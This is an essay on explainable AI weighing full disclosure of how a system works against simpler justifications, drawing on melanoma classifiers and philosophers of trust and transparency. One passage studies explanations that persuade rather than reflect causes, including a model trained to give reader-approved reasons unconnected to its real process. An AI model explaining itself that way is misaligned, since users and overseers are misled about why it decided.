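# Explanations that keep users' trust versus full disclosure of how an AI system works

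## Explanation, disclosure and trust: the problem in one example

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that tries to help people understand why an AI system produced a given output. It exists because most current systems learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter observed in *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2019) that a trained network can hold millions of interdependent values, and that the function they compute may be too complex for people to comprehend. Doctors, loan officers and judges still act on the outputs of such systems, and the people affected by their decisions often want reasons.

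Designers can broadly choose between full disclosure, which gives users the internal account (a complete, unsimplified description of how the system actually produced its output), and a shorter account that users can follow and will probably accept. These options conflict when the detailed account confuses or alarms people, and also when the account that people accept is incomplete or false. How serious the conflict is depends on what is meant by "explanation" and "trust", each of which has several meanings.

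### Three answers to "why?"

Suppose someone photographs a dark spot on their arm and a phone app marks it as suspicious. Such apps exist. In a 2023 audit, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, examined five skin-lesion classifiers, two of them smartphone apps for consumers. The usual task is to tell melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, from look-alikes such as the nevus, or common mole. The user asks why the app flagged the spot, and the app could display any of these:

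- An internal account: a heat map laid over the photograph, brightest where the image raised the melanoma score most, with a file of the network's numerical weights.
- A justification: "The spot has an irregular border and uneven colour."
- A biographical account: "The developers trained this system on about 21,000 magnified images of skin lesions and tested it on about 2,600 others, where it flagged 93% of the melanomas and 21% of the other lesions."

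All three could be true of the same photograph. The heat map concerns the computation, the justification concerns the spot, and the biographical account concerns the system's training, its record and hence what it can judge reliably. (Its figures follow a real melanoma classifier, which Giavina-Bianchi, Vitor and colleagues (2023) describe in *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques*.)

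The heat map discloses less than it seems to. A common method, Grad-CAM, works on the last image-processing layer of the network, which holds a stack of small grids, each responding to some visual pattern. For every grid *k*, the method calculates how much the melanoma score *y* would change if the value *A* at each position changed slightly, and averages the results over all *Z* positions to get a weight, α_k = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂A_k. It then multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the grids together, and discards negative values in the total. The result marks places in the photograph but doesn't show what the network found there. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, call this the interpretability gap: a dermatologist who finds a telling feature under the bright patch will assume that the network used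 it, but cannot be sure. The review *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision* warns that the maps are often noisy, can shift with small changes to the image, and do not prove that a model is clinically reliable.

A fuller account of what drives a classifier's output would look stranger. DeGrave and colleagues trained image generators to alter each picture until the classifier's output changed, then had two dermatologists note the differences across thousands of image pairs. All five classifiers responded to how dark the lesion was, mostly in the direction a dermatologist would. Some also responded to hair, the texture of the surrounding skin and the photograph's colour balance. The researchers checked the effect of colour balance by tinting 20,260 images. A pinker tint shifted the predictions of one classifier, DeepDerm, towards "benign" and those of the app Scanoma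 towards "malignant". DeGrave and colleagues think heat maps would probably miss most of these influences, because such features overlap or spread across the whole image.

The justification comes from a checklist that doctors and patients use to recognise melanoma, which includes asymmetry, border irregularity and colour variation. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) distinguish explanations, which describe how a decision was made, from justifications, which give reasons that aim to make it acceptable. Those reasons need not be what caused the decision. The border may really be irregular, and irregular borders may suggest melanoma, even if the network's decision depended heavily on the tint of the photograph.

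That separation is easy to build. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) used one network to classify images as melanoma or nevus, then gave the result to a separate language model, GPT-4V, with instructions only to explain it. GPT-4V's text was a post-hoc explanation, one that the system or a separate method produces after the output. These explanations rarely included invented features, but they often relied on ambiguous ones. When the classifier mistook an unusual but benign mole for melanoma, the explanation cited a mismatch between the two halves of the mole's shape.

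Grad-CAM maps are post-hoc too, although they draw on the network's own values, so the label "post-hoc" alone does not show whether an explanation is accurate. The philosopher Boris Babic criticized post-hoc explanations in general at a 2022 panel, reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*. He compared them to a court clerk who says that a judge denied parole because the prisoner wore an orange shirt. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) develops the case for justification.

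### Faithful and plausible explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper about language software, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two standards that researchers use to judge explanations. A faithful explanation accurately reflects how the model reached its output, while a plausible one convinces its audience. A report that the app reacted to a pink tint could be faithful but convince nobody. The text about the irregular border is plausible but not guaranteed to be faithful.

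Nobody can tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model just by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a person who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation, so human approval can only measure plausibility. Better performance by users does not show that an explanation is faithful either. They imagine a program that highlights words in a text as the grounds for its answer, but picks random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although none of the highlights would show how the program reached its answer.

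Researchers therefore test faithfulness by removing from the model's input whatever the explanation marks as important and checking whether the output changes. Chanda and colleagues did this by scrambling the pixels that their heat maps highlighted. But every such test rests on assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes the available measures as proxies that might capture different aspects of faithfulness.

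Perfect scores are unlikely because an explanation that a person can read is a summary, and summaries lose information. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or range of inputs. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare simplified explanations to Newtonian physics, which serves engineers well because they know where it stops being accurate. A patient who does not know where an explanation of the app is inaccurate may be misled by an account that would help a specialist.

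A designer can also try to make the reasons a system gives match the causes of its output. The system that Chanda and colleagues built first predicts whether each item on a dermatologists' list is present, and diagnoses melanoma only if it finds at least two melanoma characteristics. Detecting "black dots at the periphery" is therefore both a reason for the diagnosis and a step in producing it. How the network detects the dots is still unclear. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn that claims of built-in interpretability need the same testing as post-hoc methods.

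The same two researchers argue in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) that pursuing plausibility, even as an extra, is an ethical issue, because users want to understand the decision process and an explanation designed to persuade them serves a different interest. Their worst case is a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, finds the attached explanation convincing, and wrongly takes it for the model's reasoning.

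### Trust, reliance and warrant

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2021) gives the definition of trust that fits the app best. A person trusts a model when they believe it can keep a certain "contract" and accept vulnerability to what it does. The contract is whatever behaviour the person counts on. One user might count on the app to flag a melanoma if there is one, another on its working as well on dark skin as on light skin. The app might keep one contract and break the other, so whether someone trusts it depends on which contract is meant. Trust also requires something to be at stake, so trying the app on a mole that a laboratory has already cleared doesn't involve trust.

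Reliance is behaviour, here whether the user books an appointment. Jacovi and Miller use the word only for tools to which nobody attributes intentions, such as a stool that bears one's weight, but experimenters commonly use it for acting on a system's output, which they can observe directly. Trust and reliance can diverge. Chanda and colleagues had 116 clinicians diagnose lesions with only the machine's diagnosis to help them, and later with an explanation as well. Explanations raised the clinicians' stated trust by 17.5%. Their agreement with the machine rose from 77.1% to 79.5% of cases, and their accuracy rose only from 72.3% to 73.2%, a difference that chance could easily produce.

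Higher trust is therefore not necessarily good. For Jacovi and Miller, trust should be warranted, meaning that it results from the model's actual trustworthiness, its capacity to keep the contract. To test this, one can measure how much people trust the app, change how good it is (by crippling the classifier, say, or replacing it with a perfect one), and measure trust again. The more trust moves with the change, the more of it was warranted. Trust based on an attractive interface would stay the same, and it is unwarranted even if the app is excellent and never fails its users.

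Intrinsic trust, one of two forms of warranted trust, arises when the user follows the model's true reasoning and finds that it matches their own idea of good reasoning, as when a doctor cites respectable studies for a diagnosis. Both conditions are hard to meet. Someone with no idea how a mole should be judged cannot gain intrinsic trust from even the simplest explanation. The melanoma checklist gives lay users such an idea, which may be part of why the justification appeals to them. But if the justification misdescribes what the network did, users are not following its true reasoning, and their trust only looks intrinsic. The measured effect of shared reasons can also be small. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, when clinician and machine agreed on the diagnosis, trust rose only slightly with the overlap in their reasons (a correlation of 0.087).

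Extrinsic trust is based on behaviour, as when a patient trusts a doctor who has a long history of correct diagnoses. Users do not need to know how the model works, but they need grounds to trust the evaluation and, above all, to believe that the test cases resemble their own. That belief can be wrong. DeGrave and colleagues tested the five classifiers on clinic photographs that were not in their training data, and all five performed unsatisfactorily. Where outside checks are strong, though, people trust things without knowing how they work. The speakers at the Schwartz Reisman Institute panel gave the example of prescription drugs, which patients take without knowing the biochemistry because regulators oversee the testing.

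### When lost trust is a cost

Publishing the internal account may reduce users' trust in a contract, such as that the app flags melanomas at its advertised rate. If the app does flag melanomas at that rate, some users will now ignore warnings they should have acted on. Jacovi and Miller describe this as disuse, the result of trustworthiness exceeding trust, and it is a real harm of disclosure. If the app falls short of that rate, users were misusing it, and the fall in trust protects them.

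In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) studied a classifier that belongs to the second case. In their images, 46% of the benign lesions appeared next to a coloured calibration patch, and none of the malignant ones did. The classifier learned to treat the patch as a sign that a lesion was benign. When the researchers pasted patches into photographs of malignant lesions, misdiagnoses rose significantly. A patient who lost confidence in the classifier after learning this would be right to do so.

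The audit by DeGrave and colleagues found that some classifiers respond to brown spots on the skin around the lesion. No established guideline for diagnosing melanoma lists such spots, but they may indicate age or past exposure to the sun, which is a risk factor. Suppose an app is more accurate because it uses them. A user who reads that the verdict depended partly on freckles elsewhere on the arm may well delete the app and lose the benefit of that accuracy. The freckles and the calibration patch sound equally irrelevant to a lay reader, and the internal account alone does not show which of them is a reason to distrust the system.

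Users can also trust a model on some cases and not on others. Jacovi and Miller imagine a model that is right only half the time overall, but more often for some groups of cases than for others. An explanation that exposes this pattern lets users trust the model where it does well and ignore it elsewhere. For the classifier with the calibration patches, the ideal disclosure would make people wary of "benign" verdicts on photographs that contain a patch, without changing their trust in its other verdicts.

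Several kinds of evidence bear on how often each case occurs. Philosophical argument can establish what users are owed and whether good reasons can substitute for causes, but not how users react. Formal models and tests of systems' self-reports bear on whether there is a true internal account to disclose. Experiments can measure trust and reliance, and comprehension studies can check whether people correctly understand an explanation, including the reasoning trace that a language model writes before its answer.

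An experiment can separate deserved from undeserved trust only if the system is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Xu and colleagues showed 623 lay people ten correct and two incorrect verdicts each. When the verdicts came with the language model's text, correct ones raised participants' accuracy by 13.4 percentage points and incorrect ones lowered it by 21.1. When participants saw only the verdict and a confidence score, their accuracy rose by 8.6 points and fell by 14.6. On a harder task, the system's errors had almost no effect on the accuracy of 153 primary care physicians.

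Product documents and laws show what companies tell users, or must tell them, but not how this affects users. Surveys show what patients, doctors or regulators say they want to know. This matters when designers fit an account to a reader's role, though people may later ignore information they wanted. Design studies of biographical accounts can come closest to Jacovi and Miller's own test if researchers vary how good the system really is and check whether users' trust changes accordingly.

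## Philosophical arguments that disclosure can weaken trust

Several philosophers have concluded that demands for openness can damage trust. A doctor who knows that outsiders will examine her reasons may write down different ones, or may treat the patient differently. These philosophers mostly had human experts in mind, such as doctors, scientists and officials, so some steps of their arguments fit an AI system better than others. A skin-lesion app, unlike the doctor, gives the same verdict on a photograph whether or not anyone will later read how it got there.

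### Reasons invented for the public

In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures on trust, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that demands for universal transparency were likely to encourage evasions and half-truths, which would leave the public with less reason to trust anyone. People who know that the public will see everything they write, she said, "may massage the truth". Head teachers and employers, for example, may write reports and references so bland that readers learn nothing from them.

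An employer may hide their real opinion behind a bland reference to avoid a quarrel. In *Transparency is Surveillance*, C. Thi Nguyen (2022) adds a motive specific to experts, who know that non-experts would misunderstand their real reasons. For example, a doctor may choose a treatment on trained instinct but have to record a reason that fits the official diagnostic criteria. She can supply one, and if she also records the evidence, nobody will easily notice that it wasn't her real reason. Readers who learn that this is common have grounds to doubt every recorded reason, including the honest ones.

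O'Neill described a tendency but didn't estimate how strong it is. Her argument applies only where people have both a motive to misreport their reasons and enough freedom to do it. Stricter monitoring would remove that freedom, but Nguyen thinks the result could be worse.

### Experts who act only on reasons outsiders can follow

Nguyen's worry is that experts will change their decisions as well as their paperwork. He calls this epistemic intrusion ("epistemic" means concerning knowledge), and it arises when experts must open their work to non-experts who will assess it. The argument has four steps:

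1. Public transparency requires experts to justify their actions to non-experts.
2. Non-experts cannot grasp many of the reasons on which experts act.
3. Experts therefore come under pressure to offer justifications that non-experts can grasp.
4. This pressure distorts, to a greater or lesser degree, what experts say and do.

The argument depends mainly on the claim that experts' reasons are inaccessible to outsiders. Some expert reasoning is fully written out but takes training to assess, such as a statistician's judgment that a colleague ran many analyses and reported only the favourable one. Other expert knowledge is tacit. An experienced paediatrician can tell at a glance from a baby's skin tone, movement and eye contact that it needs urgent care, without applying any rule she could state. Critics object that experts can explain a good deal of what they do. Nguyen accepts this, because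 the argument requires only that some expertise be tacit.

His example is the National Endowment for the Arts, a US government agency that funds the arts. Early in its history, critics in Congress suspected it of favouritism and complained that the plays it supported sold too few tickets. If the agency had replied that the plays were daring or groundbreaking, people who know little about theatre could not have told whether it meant this or was covering up giving money to friends, though anyone can read box-office receipts.

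Nguyen describes three ways experts might respond to such pressure. The mildest is deception, where the agency picks plays on merit and invents a commercial reason afterwards. That is hard to do when box-office receipts are public. Under limitation, the agency drops every play that is unlikely to sell and chooses among the rest on merit. Under guidance, from the start it looks for plays likely to sell, and its knowledge of theatre hardly matters any more.

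Congress did make the complaint, but Nguyen only imagines how the agency might have adapted. His evidence that guidance happens comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied US law schools after the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* began to rank them. Administrators at first weighed the ranking against other values, but within a decade most seemed to treat it as their main goal. Nguyen chose numerical measures because they show the effect most starkly. But rankings bring money and prestige, so they are weaker evidence about a written explanation that brings its author neither.

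Nguyen thinks the public can judge experts by their results rather than their reasoning when outsiders can recognise success, as with bridges that stay up. But he thinks outsiders often wrongly believe they can recognise it. For years the US organisation Charity Navigator rated charities chiefly on how low their overheads were, and Nguyen himself used the ratings. Charities competed for donors by cutting staff and salaries, which past a certain point made them worse at their work.

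A melanoma app is more like the bridge, because laboratory tests on removed tissue can establish how many cancers it missed, and patients understand such a count. A biographical account that reports this record doesn't require the app to give reasons, so the pressure would fall on the choice of measure. If customers compared apps only by the share of melanomas they catch, a developer could improve that figure by having the app flag more moles, including harmless ones. Publishing the false-alarm rate next to it would show the increase in false alarms.

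### Reasons that need a shared background

Nguyen's other argument does not depend on technical training. It concerns "intimate reasons", which only the members of some community can fully appreciate:

1. Some reasons are fully available only to members of a particular community.
2. Members often act on such reasons, so outsiders cannot fully see why they act as they do.
3. Transparency requires members to justify themselves in terms that outsiders accept.
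4. This requirement distorts both what members do and how they justify it.

Outsiders may understand the words of an explanation without grasping how much they matter. Nguyen saw this at a university whose support programme for LGBTQ+ students was staffed by members and allies of that community. The staff wanted safe spaces that only LGBTQ+ students could enter, and needed administrators to approve the plan. The administrators followed the reasoning in a minimal sense, but gave it far less weight than their concern that the spaces would be discriminatory. The university had chosen these staff because their experience made them sensitive to things that others miss, and then asked them to persuade people who lacked that experience.

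Nguyen presents this argument as a sketch, and it conflicts with many theories on which something must be accessible to everybody to count as a reason. The administrators in the example may also have understood the case for safe spaces fully, but still thought it wrong to exclude other students. Someone who cannot follow a group's reasons would struggle to tell whether the administrators misunderstood the case or disagreed with it.

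Both arguments share this difficulty. Nguyen concedes that judgments nobody can explain draw on expertise and sensitivity but can also hide corruption and bias. Philosophy departments used to hire largely on an intuitive sense of who was "good at philosophy", which helped to keep the profession dominated by white men, and it took plain numbers to demonstrate the bias. Nguyen therefore wants transparency through occasional inspections, carried out where possible by people who know the field. But if the public leaves inspection to expert regulators, it has to decide whether to trust them.

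### Openness in science communication

In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, Stephen John (2018) worries about how disclosure affects the audience, whereas O'Neill and Nguyen worry about how it affects the expert. Using climate science as his example, John denies that scientists have any basic obligation to be sincere, honest, open or transparent.

*Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust* (Alfred Moore, 2018) sets out John's reasoning. Someone who accepts a scientific claim on trust assumes that she should believe whatever meets scientific standards, and that scientific institutions work well enough for their endorsement to be a sign that a claim meets those standards. Climate sceptics typically dispute the second assumption. John argues that most people judge how well the institutions work by a "folk philosophy of science", a popular picture of how good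 science looks. For instance, they may believe that healthy science always encourages open debate, when some dogmatism can be useful. Accurate information about how scientists work can then lead people to reject well-founded claims.

In 2009, just before an international summit, someone published a cache of emails between climate scientists. One email mentioned a "trick" to "hide the decline" in a temperature series. Several inquiries followed. Moore judges that the emails revealed nothing like fraud, and that most of the uproar came from lay people who misread private talk between scientists. But misreading may not explain all of it. The scientists also wrote about keeping two papers out of a major climate report and about getting around freedom-of-information requests, and even a reader who understands how science works could object to that.

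John's remedy is for scientists to "well-lead" their audience, the benevolent counterpart of misleading it. They should bring people to the best-supported beliefs, even if that means glossing over complications or sounding more certain than they are. But he says they must not engage in "wishful speaking", a phrase modelled on wishful thinking. Some economists already do something like well-leading. The economist Dani Rodrik has described colleagues who argue in seminars about the uncertain effects of trade agreements, then drop every caveat in public to avoid giving "ammunition to the barbarians".

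Moore compares this to the paternalism once common in medicine. In a survey published in 1961, about 90% of doctors said they would choose not to tell patients they had cancer. Joshua Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, also counts John among the "epistemic paternalists", who would manage what people know for their own good, and rejects the position. Moore's more damaging objection is practical. Scientists cannot announce that they are well-leading, because the announcement would stop it from working. The method also requires an audience that already trusts them, and it backfires if exposed. It therefore has little to offer in a dispute like the one over climate change, where people are suspicious from the start.

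*Lying increases trust in science* agrees with John about the cause of the problem but not about the solution. It finds that openness about good news raises trust and openness about bad news lowers it, and attributes this to the public's belief that science is infallible. It recommends correcting that belief through education.

Moore also suggests that outsiders can contribute. AIDS activists who challenged the design of clinical trials had no scientific credentials at first, but their criticism could improve the research because the experts' knowledge was incomplete. Most people judge experts with the help of what Moore calls trust proxies, such as a parliamentary committee, a newspaper or a campaign group that has looked into the matter for them. Few patients would read a technical audit of a skin-lesion app, but a patients' organisation could, and its verdict might reach them. On this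 view, distrust is useful because it prompts the scrutiny that makes experts behave better.

### Interpretation in medicine

The same dispute has also arisen in vaccine policy. Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik (2023), in *Expertise, disagreement, and trust in vaccine science and policy*, argue that trustworthy experts acknowledge uncertainty and disagreement and are clear about the values behind their recommendations. Almassi (2025), in *Glass Hospitals*, agrees that experts must be honest but finds "transparency" a poor guide to what honesty requires. It is unclear whether a transparent expert must volunteer information or only answer questions, and whether she must help people understand it or only let them see it.

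Almassi uses the case of Andrew Wakefield to test whether a doctor who recommends childhood vaccines should mention his dissent. Wakefield claimed that a vaccine was linked to autism. The journal retracted his research and other scientists have not reproduced it, but some parents still trust him. Mentioning his claim to one family would waste the appointment, or even make the claim seem more respectable, while saying nothing to another family would leave a real fear unanswered. Neither a rule of always disclosing disagreement nor a rule of never mentioning discredited views works for both families, so the doctor has to interpret the evidence for each one.

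That gives the doctor considerable discretion, which Almassi limits with a test from the philosopher Annette Baier. A relationship of trust is morally corrupt to the extent that it depends on something that would destroy it if the trusting person found out. Friends who plan a surprise party pass the test because the friendship will survive the discovery. A health official who would answer awkward questions truthfully, but is relieved that nobody asks them, fails it. So does an expert who admits an inconvenient fact in words she knows her audience won't follow. John's well-leading also seems to fail, since on Moore's account it works only while the audience is unaware of it.

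Interpretation takes time, as Almassi admits, and overworked doctors have little. Interpretation also makes patients more dependent, because a patient who receives a selection of the facts relies on the doctor both for their truth and for the judgment that nothing important is missing. With raw disclosure, she would still depend on an expert to explain the information. Almassi also phrases Baier's test as a question experts ask themselves, and a patient cannot check their answer.

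### Justifications for public decisions

Karl de Fine Licht and Jenny de Fine Licht (2020), in *Artificial intelligence, transparency, and public decision-making*, apply similar concerns to governments that use AI. They examine perceived legitimacy, the public's sense that a decision and those who made it deserve acceptance. Their starting point is a sketch in the television comedy *Little Britain* in which an official types in a claimant's details and reports only that "Computer says no". They observe that the scene would be more absurd if the official turned the screen round to show the claimant an inscrutable algorithm.

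Transparency in process shows how a decision was made, while transparency in rationale gives the reasons for it and identifies who is responsible. Full transparency would include both, at every stage of a system's life. Officials would have to publish their discussions of the system's goals, programmers would have to publish their deliberations and training data, and the agency would have to publish the source code and records of use.

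De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht expect several harms from this:

- Officials who deliberate before an audience find it hard to change their minds or to ask questions that sound stupid, and AI raises many such questions.
- If the public is to understand the code, programmers will have to simplify it, which may worsen its decisions and make the system easier to game.
- Citizens will struggle to find the relevant facts in a mass of material, and some will suspect that the real code is hidden elsewhere.
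- Real decision-making is messier than people imagine, so seeing it may disappoint them. Some experiments have indeed found that openness lowers acceptance.

A short justification would avoid most of these problems. In one example, a bank's software turns down a loan. The clerk could tell the customer that a loan of this size requires a certain amount of collateral (property the bank can claim if she stops paying), that a given percentage of borrowers with less collateral have defaulted, and that she is 100 short. If she thinks this is unfair, the clerk can start an appeal. Auditors and researchers would still have access to the system itself.

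De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht use "justification" and "explanation" almost interchangeably, which obscures a complication in the loan example. If the software applies a collateral threshold, the customer can find the missing 100 and expect a loan. But if it combines dozens of factors and the clerk tells her only the most presentable one, she may find the money and still be refused.

One objection is that people can perceive a decision as legitimate when it is not. A bank could explain an unjust lending rule so courteously that customers accept it, and their trust would be unwarranted. De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht prefer giving reasons to disclosing the process only "if perceived legitimacy is the goal", and they acknowledge that their analysis rests on many assumptions and guesses. They also argue that some of the acceptance would be deserved. Borrowing from John Stuart Mill, they suggest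 that officials who know they must give reasons will work out in advance how they could defend their decisions, and so decide more carefully.

That argument fails if officials decide first and make up respectable reasons later, a practice known as window-dressing. The reply to this objection draws on Daniel Naurin's study of lobbyists in the European Union, who have to present serious arguments even behind closed doors. If even lobbyists do so, public officials might behave much the same in private as in public. This is weak evidence for the claim, since a serious argument can still be a pretext.

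In *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy*, Bryn Williams-Jones (2026) regards transparency as first an ethical obligation to the public and only second a tool for producing trust. He would therefore reject judging disclosure mainly by its effect on trust. If he is right, evidence that disclosure lowers trust can inform how institutions should disclose, but it does not excuse them from disclosing.

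### What carries over to a machine

Nguyen's claim that outsiders cannot grasp expert reasons applies to trained networks at least as well as to paediatricians. A lay reader cannot tell, for example, whether freckles elsewhere on the arm are a good reason for a verdict on a mole. But specialists can investigate a network's tacit knowledge in ways that they cannot investigate a person's. Nobody can test a paediatrician's intuition on thousands of slightly altered cases, but DeGrave and colleagues did something close to that with their skin-lesion classifiers.

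The pressure to give acceptable reasons also affects people and software differently, because an app has no career to protect and will not become evasive when watched. De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht's argument for sheltering discussion therefore applies to the meetings in which people set a system's goals and build it. It does not justify concealing the finished system, although the risk that people will game it might.

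Developers, however, do have reputations and customers, and they decide what form an explanation takes. All three of Nguyen's responses have counterparts in software. The separately written explanations in the study by Xu and colleagues were structured like deception, though nobody intended to deceive. Programmers who simplify a system until the public can follow it accept a limitation. The checklist-based classifier that Chanda and colleagues built resembles guidance, because recognised reasons determine its verdict. Nguyen objects to guidance because it discards expertise, but this checklist came from dermatologists, so guidance is not always a loss.

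Training could also lead a model to give reasons that sound right regardless of what led to its output. If developers reward a model for explanations that readers approve of, they are selecting for what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. The result would be the one O'Neill describes, but through a different mechanism, which requires no fear of criticism or intention to mislead.

The defences against window-dressing apply poorly to AI systems. Mill argued that people decide more carefully when they expect to answer for the decision, but an explanation generated after a decision cannot have influenced it. Naurin's lobbyists behaved well in private because other people would judge them, and a classifier is under no such constraint. Baier's test applies better because it concerns what the user's trust depends on. If a patient would stop trusting the app after learning that a separate program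 had written its reasons afterwards, the developer is relying on her ignorance.

Intimate reasons apply least, since Nguyen traces them to a community's shared experiences. But the people a system affects may have such reasons, and its developers may not understand them. Nguyen raises a related problem about COMPAS, software that courts have used in sentencing to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Information about defendants' social and economic position makes the predictions more accurate, but using it tends to bring poorer people longer sentences. Choosing between accuracy and equal treatment is a question of fairness, on which programmers have no special authority. Nguyen therefore thinks transparency is particularly justified here, even though the public will still need the programmers to explain how the code implements a given idea of fairness.

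## Philosophical arguments over giving reasons instead of mechanisms

Nguyen and O'Neill worried about how disclosure affects the experts who must do it. Other philosophers doubt that a true account of a system's mechanism would help its users much, even if publishing it did no harm. They think users need good reasons for an output, even if those reasons are not what caused it.

This view relies on a distinction from the philosophy of action between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. Babic and colleagues give the example of John, who donates blood because he suspects he has a blood-borne disease and knows the blood service will test for it. His wish for an easy test explains the donation but doesn't justify it, since his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk. Software has no motives, so for an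 AI system the motivating reason is whatever caused the output.

### The case for justification alone

In its strongest form, the view is that every good argument for transparency is really an argument for justification. Its defenders imagine a system in which a black-box model, whose workings nobody can follow, recommends a decision to a human. A second model, trained on the relevant subject and on moral philosophy, then generates an argument that the recommendation is correct, and the human accepts or rejects it.

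Some philosophers prefer giving users reasons to describing mechanisms because learning systems mostly rely on proxies. A treatment is right for a patient because of its likely effects and its fit with her values, but a network uses whatever data correlate with those things. An account of the mechanism lists the proxies and leaves the user to work out what they stand for.

Suppose that Dave has late-stage cancer and a few months to live. Chemotherapy and radiotherapy might give him a few more years, but they would cause mouth ulcers and take away his appetite. Food is very important in Dave's community, and he sees little point in living if he cannot enjoy it. His doctor, Susan, has his background in her notes but overlooks it and leans towards chemotherapy. The system recommends palliative care, partly because of Dave's ethnicity, which correlates with several relevant factors. If Dave hears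 only that his ethnicity affected the result, he may reject good advice. If the second model's explanation describes how the side effects would stop him enjoying food, Susan will see that she overlooked how much this matters to him.

The justification works better here, and Dave can check it against his own life. But the example gives him exactly the preferences that his ethnicity suggests. For a patient from the same community who doesn't care about food, the recommendation could be wrong. He would have good reason to question it if he learned that the system had guessed from his ethnicity. He might also catch the error from the justification, if it mentioned food rather than some other real advantage of palliative care.

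Defenders of the view also cite an algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019, which allocated health care by each patient's predicted cost. Knowing the formula does not settle whether cost is the right criterion. If care should go to the sickest patients, cost was the wrong criterion, because black patients were sicker than white patients with the same predicted costs. But nobody could have raised this objection without knowing that the algorithm predicted costs, so the case also shows that transparency is useful.

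### Fairness, planning, challenges and trust

A two-part system seems to threaten procedural fairness, which means treating relevantly similar cases alike. Suppose a bank refuses Sam, a black applicant with a credit score of 680, on the grounds that his score is below 720, but the model refuses similar white applicants only below 660. Either threshold would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, so a loan officer who sees one case at a time will not notice the double standard. Defenders of justification reply that auditors can find it by comparing the stated reasons across cases. They add that examining the model would not settle the matter, because racial injustice has affected income, wealth and credit, so even a model that predicts repayment equally well for every group will probably use race or a proxy for it.

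That audit works only if the stated reasons are comparable. A second model that can choose among many true reasons might cite Sam's credit score, another applicant's income and someone else's debts, so the letters wouldn't contradict each other. Auditors would then have to compare the people who got loans with those who didn't. As the defenders claim, they can do this without an internal account, but they don't need the justifications either.

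People also want to know how a system decides so that they can plan. If Sam learns that the model penalises him for his race, he can do nothing about it, but he can work towards a good credit score. However, acting on the stated reason may not change the model's output. Defenders of giving reasons reply that Sam has to persuade the loan officer, who weighs the justification and can overrule the model. This reply doesn't apply to a bank where staff approve whatever the software recommends, or to a consumer app, which has no loan officer.

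On challenges, the defenders argue that facts about the world make a decision right or wrong, however the system reached it. They say Dave has no grounds for complaint, because palliative care is best for him whatever role his ethnicity played. But someone who challenges a decision usually doesn't know yet whether it is correct, and how the system reached it can be evidence about that. If the classifier that treated calibration patches as a sign of a benign lesion had assessed a photograph containing a patch, the patient would have an excellent reason to ask for a second opinion, even if the classification turned out to be right. She would not learn of that reason from a justification that mentioned only the lesion's even colour.

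The argument about trust is that showing how a model works does not make it more reliable, whereas giving reasons might make the human and the model more reliable together. Any defence of a wrong answer has to contain a false claim or a bad inference, which an expert may spot. For example, one system might be right 99% of the time but give no reasons, while another is right 80% of the time and explains its answers. When they disagree, the first is usually right. But if the second cites decisive evidence, the first has probably made one of its rare mistakes. A doctor who has weighed such reasons can also take responsibility for the decision.

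The central problem for warranted trust is that a fluent argument can raise trust in right and wrong answers alike. The defenders admit that a fluent bad argument can fool people, but treat this as a separate problem. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the system's errors misled lay people, especially when accompanied by a written explanation, but hardly affected physicians. The argument for giving reasons therefore applies better to a doctor using a decision aid than to a patient using an app.

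### Trusting what nobody understands

Babic and colleagues defend a more moderate position, that people can trust a model that is both reliable and justifiable even if nobody understands it. Their example is again a medicine: people trust paracetamol after decades of use, although researchers still do not fully know how it works. Understanding does not guarantee trust either. A simple, published formula might rank patients fairly for donated organs, except that it lowers the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. Anyone who read the formula would stop trusting it.

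The red car example does show that people can understand a system without trusting it. It also shows why transparency is useful, because patients would be right to distrust the formula and might never find its flaw without seeing it. A letter explaining one patient's low position could cite her age and health and leave out the car.

Babic and colleagues' closest analogy is with American appeal courts. An appeal judge asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and does not try to discover what really moved her. Even if the trial judge is a former prosecutor who favours the police, her decision stands as long as her stated reasoning is sound. They make an exception for evidence that she took a bribe. A model that relies on a calibration patch resembles the bribed judge. Its stated reasons may look sound even though the process behind them is flawed, and finding the flaw requires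 investigating what causes its outputs.

Babic and colleagues treat a justification as a moral argument about who gains and who loses from the use of a system. They imagine an algorithm that puts 50 older white patients in poor health ahead of 50 young black patients in good general health in a queue for kidneys. Explaining the algorithm's calculations would not make this order acceptable. Because a justification has to be a moral argument, they doubt the bolder view that machines should write it. Data can reveal what most people think is right, but slavery was wrong however many people supported it.

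People can write a justification for a hospital's kidney policy, or for one refused patient who asks, and Babic and colleagues suggest that many decisions could work that way, like appeals. But in practice nobody could write one for every photograph an app assesses.

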